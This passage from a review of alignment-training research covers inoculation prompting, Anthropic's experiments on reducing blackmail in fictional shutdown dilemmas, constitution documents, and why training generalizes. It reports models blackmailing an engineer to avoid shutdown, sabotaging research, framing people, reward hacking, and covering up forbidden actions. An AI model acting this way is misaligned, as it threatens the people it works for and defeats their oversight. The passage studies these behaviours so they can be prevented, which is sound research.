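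The procedure combines two channels by using the reward to select an answer and SFT to train the model to imitate it. The post also argues that changing the instruction may work when the developer has only a vague suspicion, such as that the model is "overfitting to the evaluation criteria". If so, inoculation may require less advance knowledge than Wichers and colleagues feared.

*How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, by one of the researchers who introduced the technique, adds that an Anthropic paper has shown the technique can also prevent misalignment from naturally occurring reward hacking. This is a more realistic case than insecure code deliberately added to the training data. The researcher was surprised that such simple instructions worked.

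A fair test of any such remedy must measure performance as well as cheating, because a model can stop cheating and also stop solving problems. *Steering RL training* compares remedies in a training environment with a loophole. It counts a remedy as successful only if the model cheats no more and performs no worse than a model trained without the loophole.

### Examples that give reasons

Good reasoning might improve a correct example, if suspicious reasoning can spoil one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model reads a company's emails, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and finds evidence of the engineer's affair. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail. It misbehaved 22% of the time across this scenario and two others, which involved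 sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

The researchers first tried the obvious remedy, training on similar dilemmas. They used Claude to generate them and kept only answers in which the model behaved well. Next, they generated better answers to the same kind of dilemma by telling Claude, for instance, to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules. They removed this instruction before training. The perfect-labels experiment used the same procedure, but with a bad instruction instead of a good one.

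| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with better reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

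The difference between 15% and 3% is the clearest evidence that reasons matter. The model declined to misbehave in both sets of examples, but in the second it more often discussed its values and obligations instead of just ignoring the temptation. The researchers found similar results when they repeated some of these measurements with equal numbers of examples.

Even so, the instruction may have improved more than the reasoning. Declining to sabotage a rival system and reporting the problem to a manager is better than only declining, but a filter for misbehaviour would accept both answers.

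The last row is more surprising. In these examples, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, without taking any action itself. Yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like those in the test. (The introduction says that the rate fell to zero, but the later figures imply about 1%.)

The advice examples worked mainly because Claude rewrote each draft answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should behave and why. Training on advice on the same subject without this step left misbehaviour at 19%, hardly better than with no training.

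Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated assessment of many kinds of misbehaviour, most of them unlike the three scenarios, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Training on dilemmas similar to the scenarios improved behaviour in those scenarios but not on the wider assessment. Such training is risky because a developer loses a warning sign without removing much of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

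### Documents that describe the norm

Anthropic also tried training on text that contains no demonstrations in the usual sense. Kutasov and colleagues generated documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems behaving well, none of them aimed at the test scenarios. They trained a base model on this material and then on ordinary chat transcripts. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. (These figures are for blackmail alone and a model at an earlier stage of training, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.)

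The effect also lasted when the researchers put a smaller Claude model through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Copies already trained on the documents started out better than copies without that training, and remained better. Anthropic's result agrees with the evidence from Gemini that early training can have a lasting influence, though here the later reward supported the same norm.

Documents that only describe bad behaviour can also change how a model behaves. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to cheat but never showed it cheating. Some documents made the models cheat more, and others made them cheat less. Hu and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

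A model may learn to recite a document without following it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models with better recall of the constitution tended to blackmail less, so the training did more than teach recitation. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they believe, and this difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Good behaviour in chat but not with tools

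Kutasov and colleagues also suggest why the original blackmail happened. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its harmlessness training consisted of conversations with a user. This had been enough when people mostly used the models for chat, but not once the models could read emails, send messages and act on their own. The researchers believe that in those situations Claude fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines.

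They base this on two findings. If a faulty reward had caused the misbehaviour, one would expect it to increase during later reinforcement learning, but it did not. Claude also behaved much worse in one scenario when the AI had a different name, which suggests that some of its good behaviour was tied to the character called Claude.

The researchers added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts to their chat exercises. The tools were useless for the task, and the user's request stayed the same, but behaviour in the dilemmas still improved faster than with the plain exercises. The gain was small, and because the tools and system prompts changed together, their separate effects are unknown. But if irrelevant tools help at all, some of the model's good behaviour must have depended on the format of an ordinary chat.

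*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the same company seven months later, is less hopeful. Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His reasons for new research include incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

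The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their data and report the best results, and the less successful versions are examples of what Lindsey describes. A developer who trains on demonstrations without similar trial and error should probably expect narrow effects. Kutasov and colleagues also tested a limited set of situations, mostly with small and mid-sized models, and they warn that the methods may work less well on more capable models.

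Lindsey mentions that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This could weaken training on reasons in particular. The reasons in Kutasov and colleagues' examples were explanations addressed to a reader, and the models' private reasoning was switched off. If a model decides without putting its reasons into words, good explanations in the training data may shape what it writes more than how it decides.

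### Inferring an agent or closing a gap

To explain these results more broadly, researchers have proposed that a model learns from an example what kind of agent would have written it, and becomes more like that agent. Insecure code written without a warning suggests someone malicious, while the same code written on request suggests someone obedient. Careful advice suggests someone with good values, who would also refuse to blackmail an engineer.

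Simpler accounts can explain many of the same findings. The formula for inoculation doesn't involve agents, and it applies equally to brevity and playfulness. Wichers and colleagues checked it on 32 combinations of traits and training conditions, and *k* was consistently close to 1, falling slightly for large changes. An association between good behaviour and the format of a prompt is enough to explain the effect of unused tools.

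One of Tan and colleagues' experiments counts against the agent view. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it generate about 30,000 lists of random numbers. Another copy, trained on the lists, named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. Adding an instruction about loving owls during training prevented this increase, as expected. An instruction about hating owls also prevented it, but one about loving birds did not. If the model had inferred that an owl-lover wrote the numbers, an instruction to hate owls shouldn't have explained them or prevented the increase. Tan and colleagues suspect that the training mainly made the word "owl" more prominent.

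The odd tastes in art and music are harder to explain without appealing to agents, because nothing in those examples is harmful. A person who praises out-of-tune recorders might be contrary in other ways too, and the instruction about malice did reduce the misalignment. But the examples are very unlike a normal assistant's answers, so training on them may have disrupted the model's earlier training. The comparison set contained popular tastes, which are harmless and ordinary. Examples that are just as strange but unmistakably kind would help separate the two explanations.

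The gap between the examples and the model's instructed behaviour helps to predict how much of a habit the model will learn, but not which other habits will change with it. The agent view is most useful for that second question. The transfer from advice about a copyright dispute to a decision not to blackmail an engineer is the best evidence for this view in these studies, because the two have almost nothing in common except the values behind them. However, Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their methods work.
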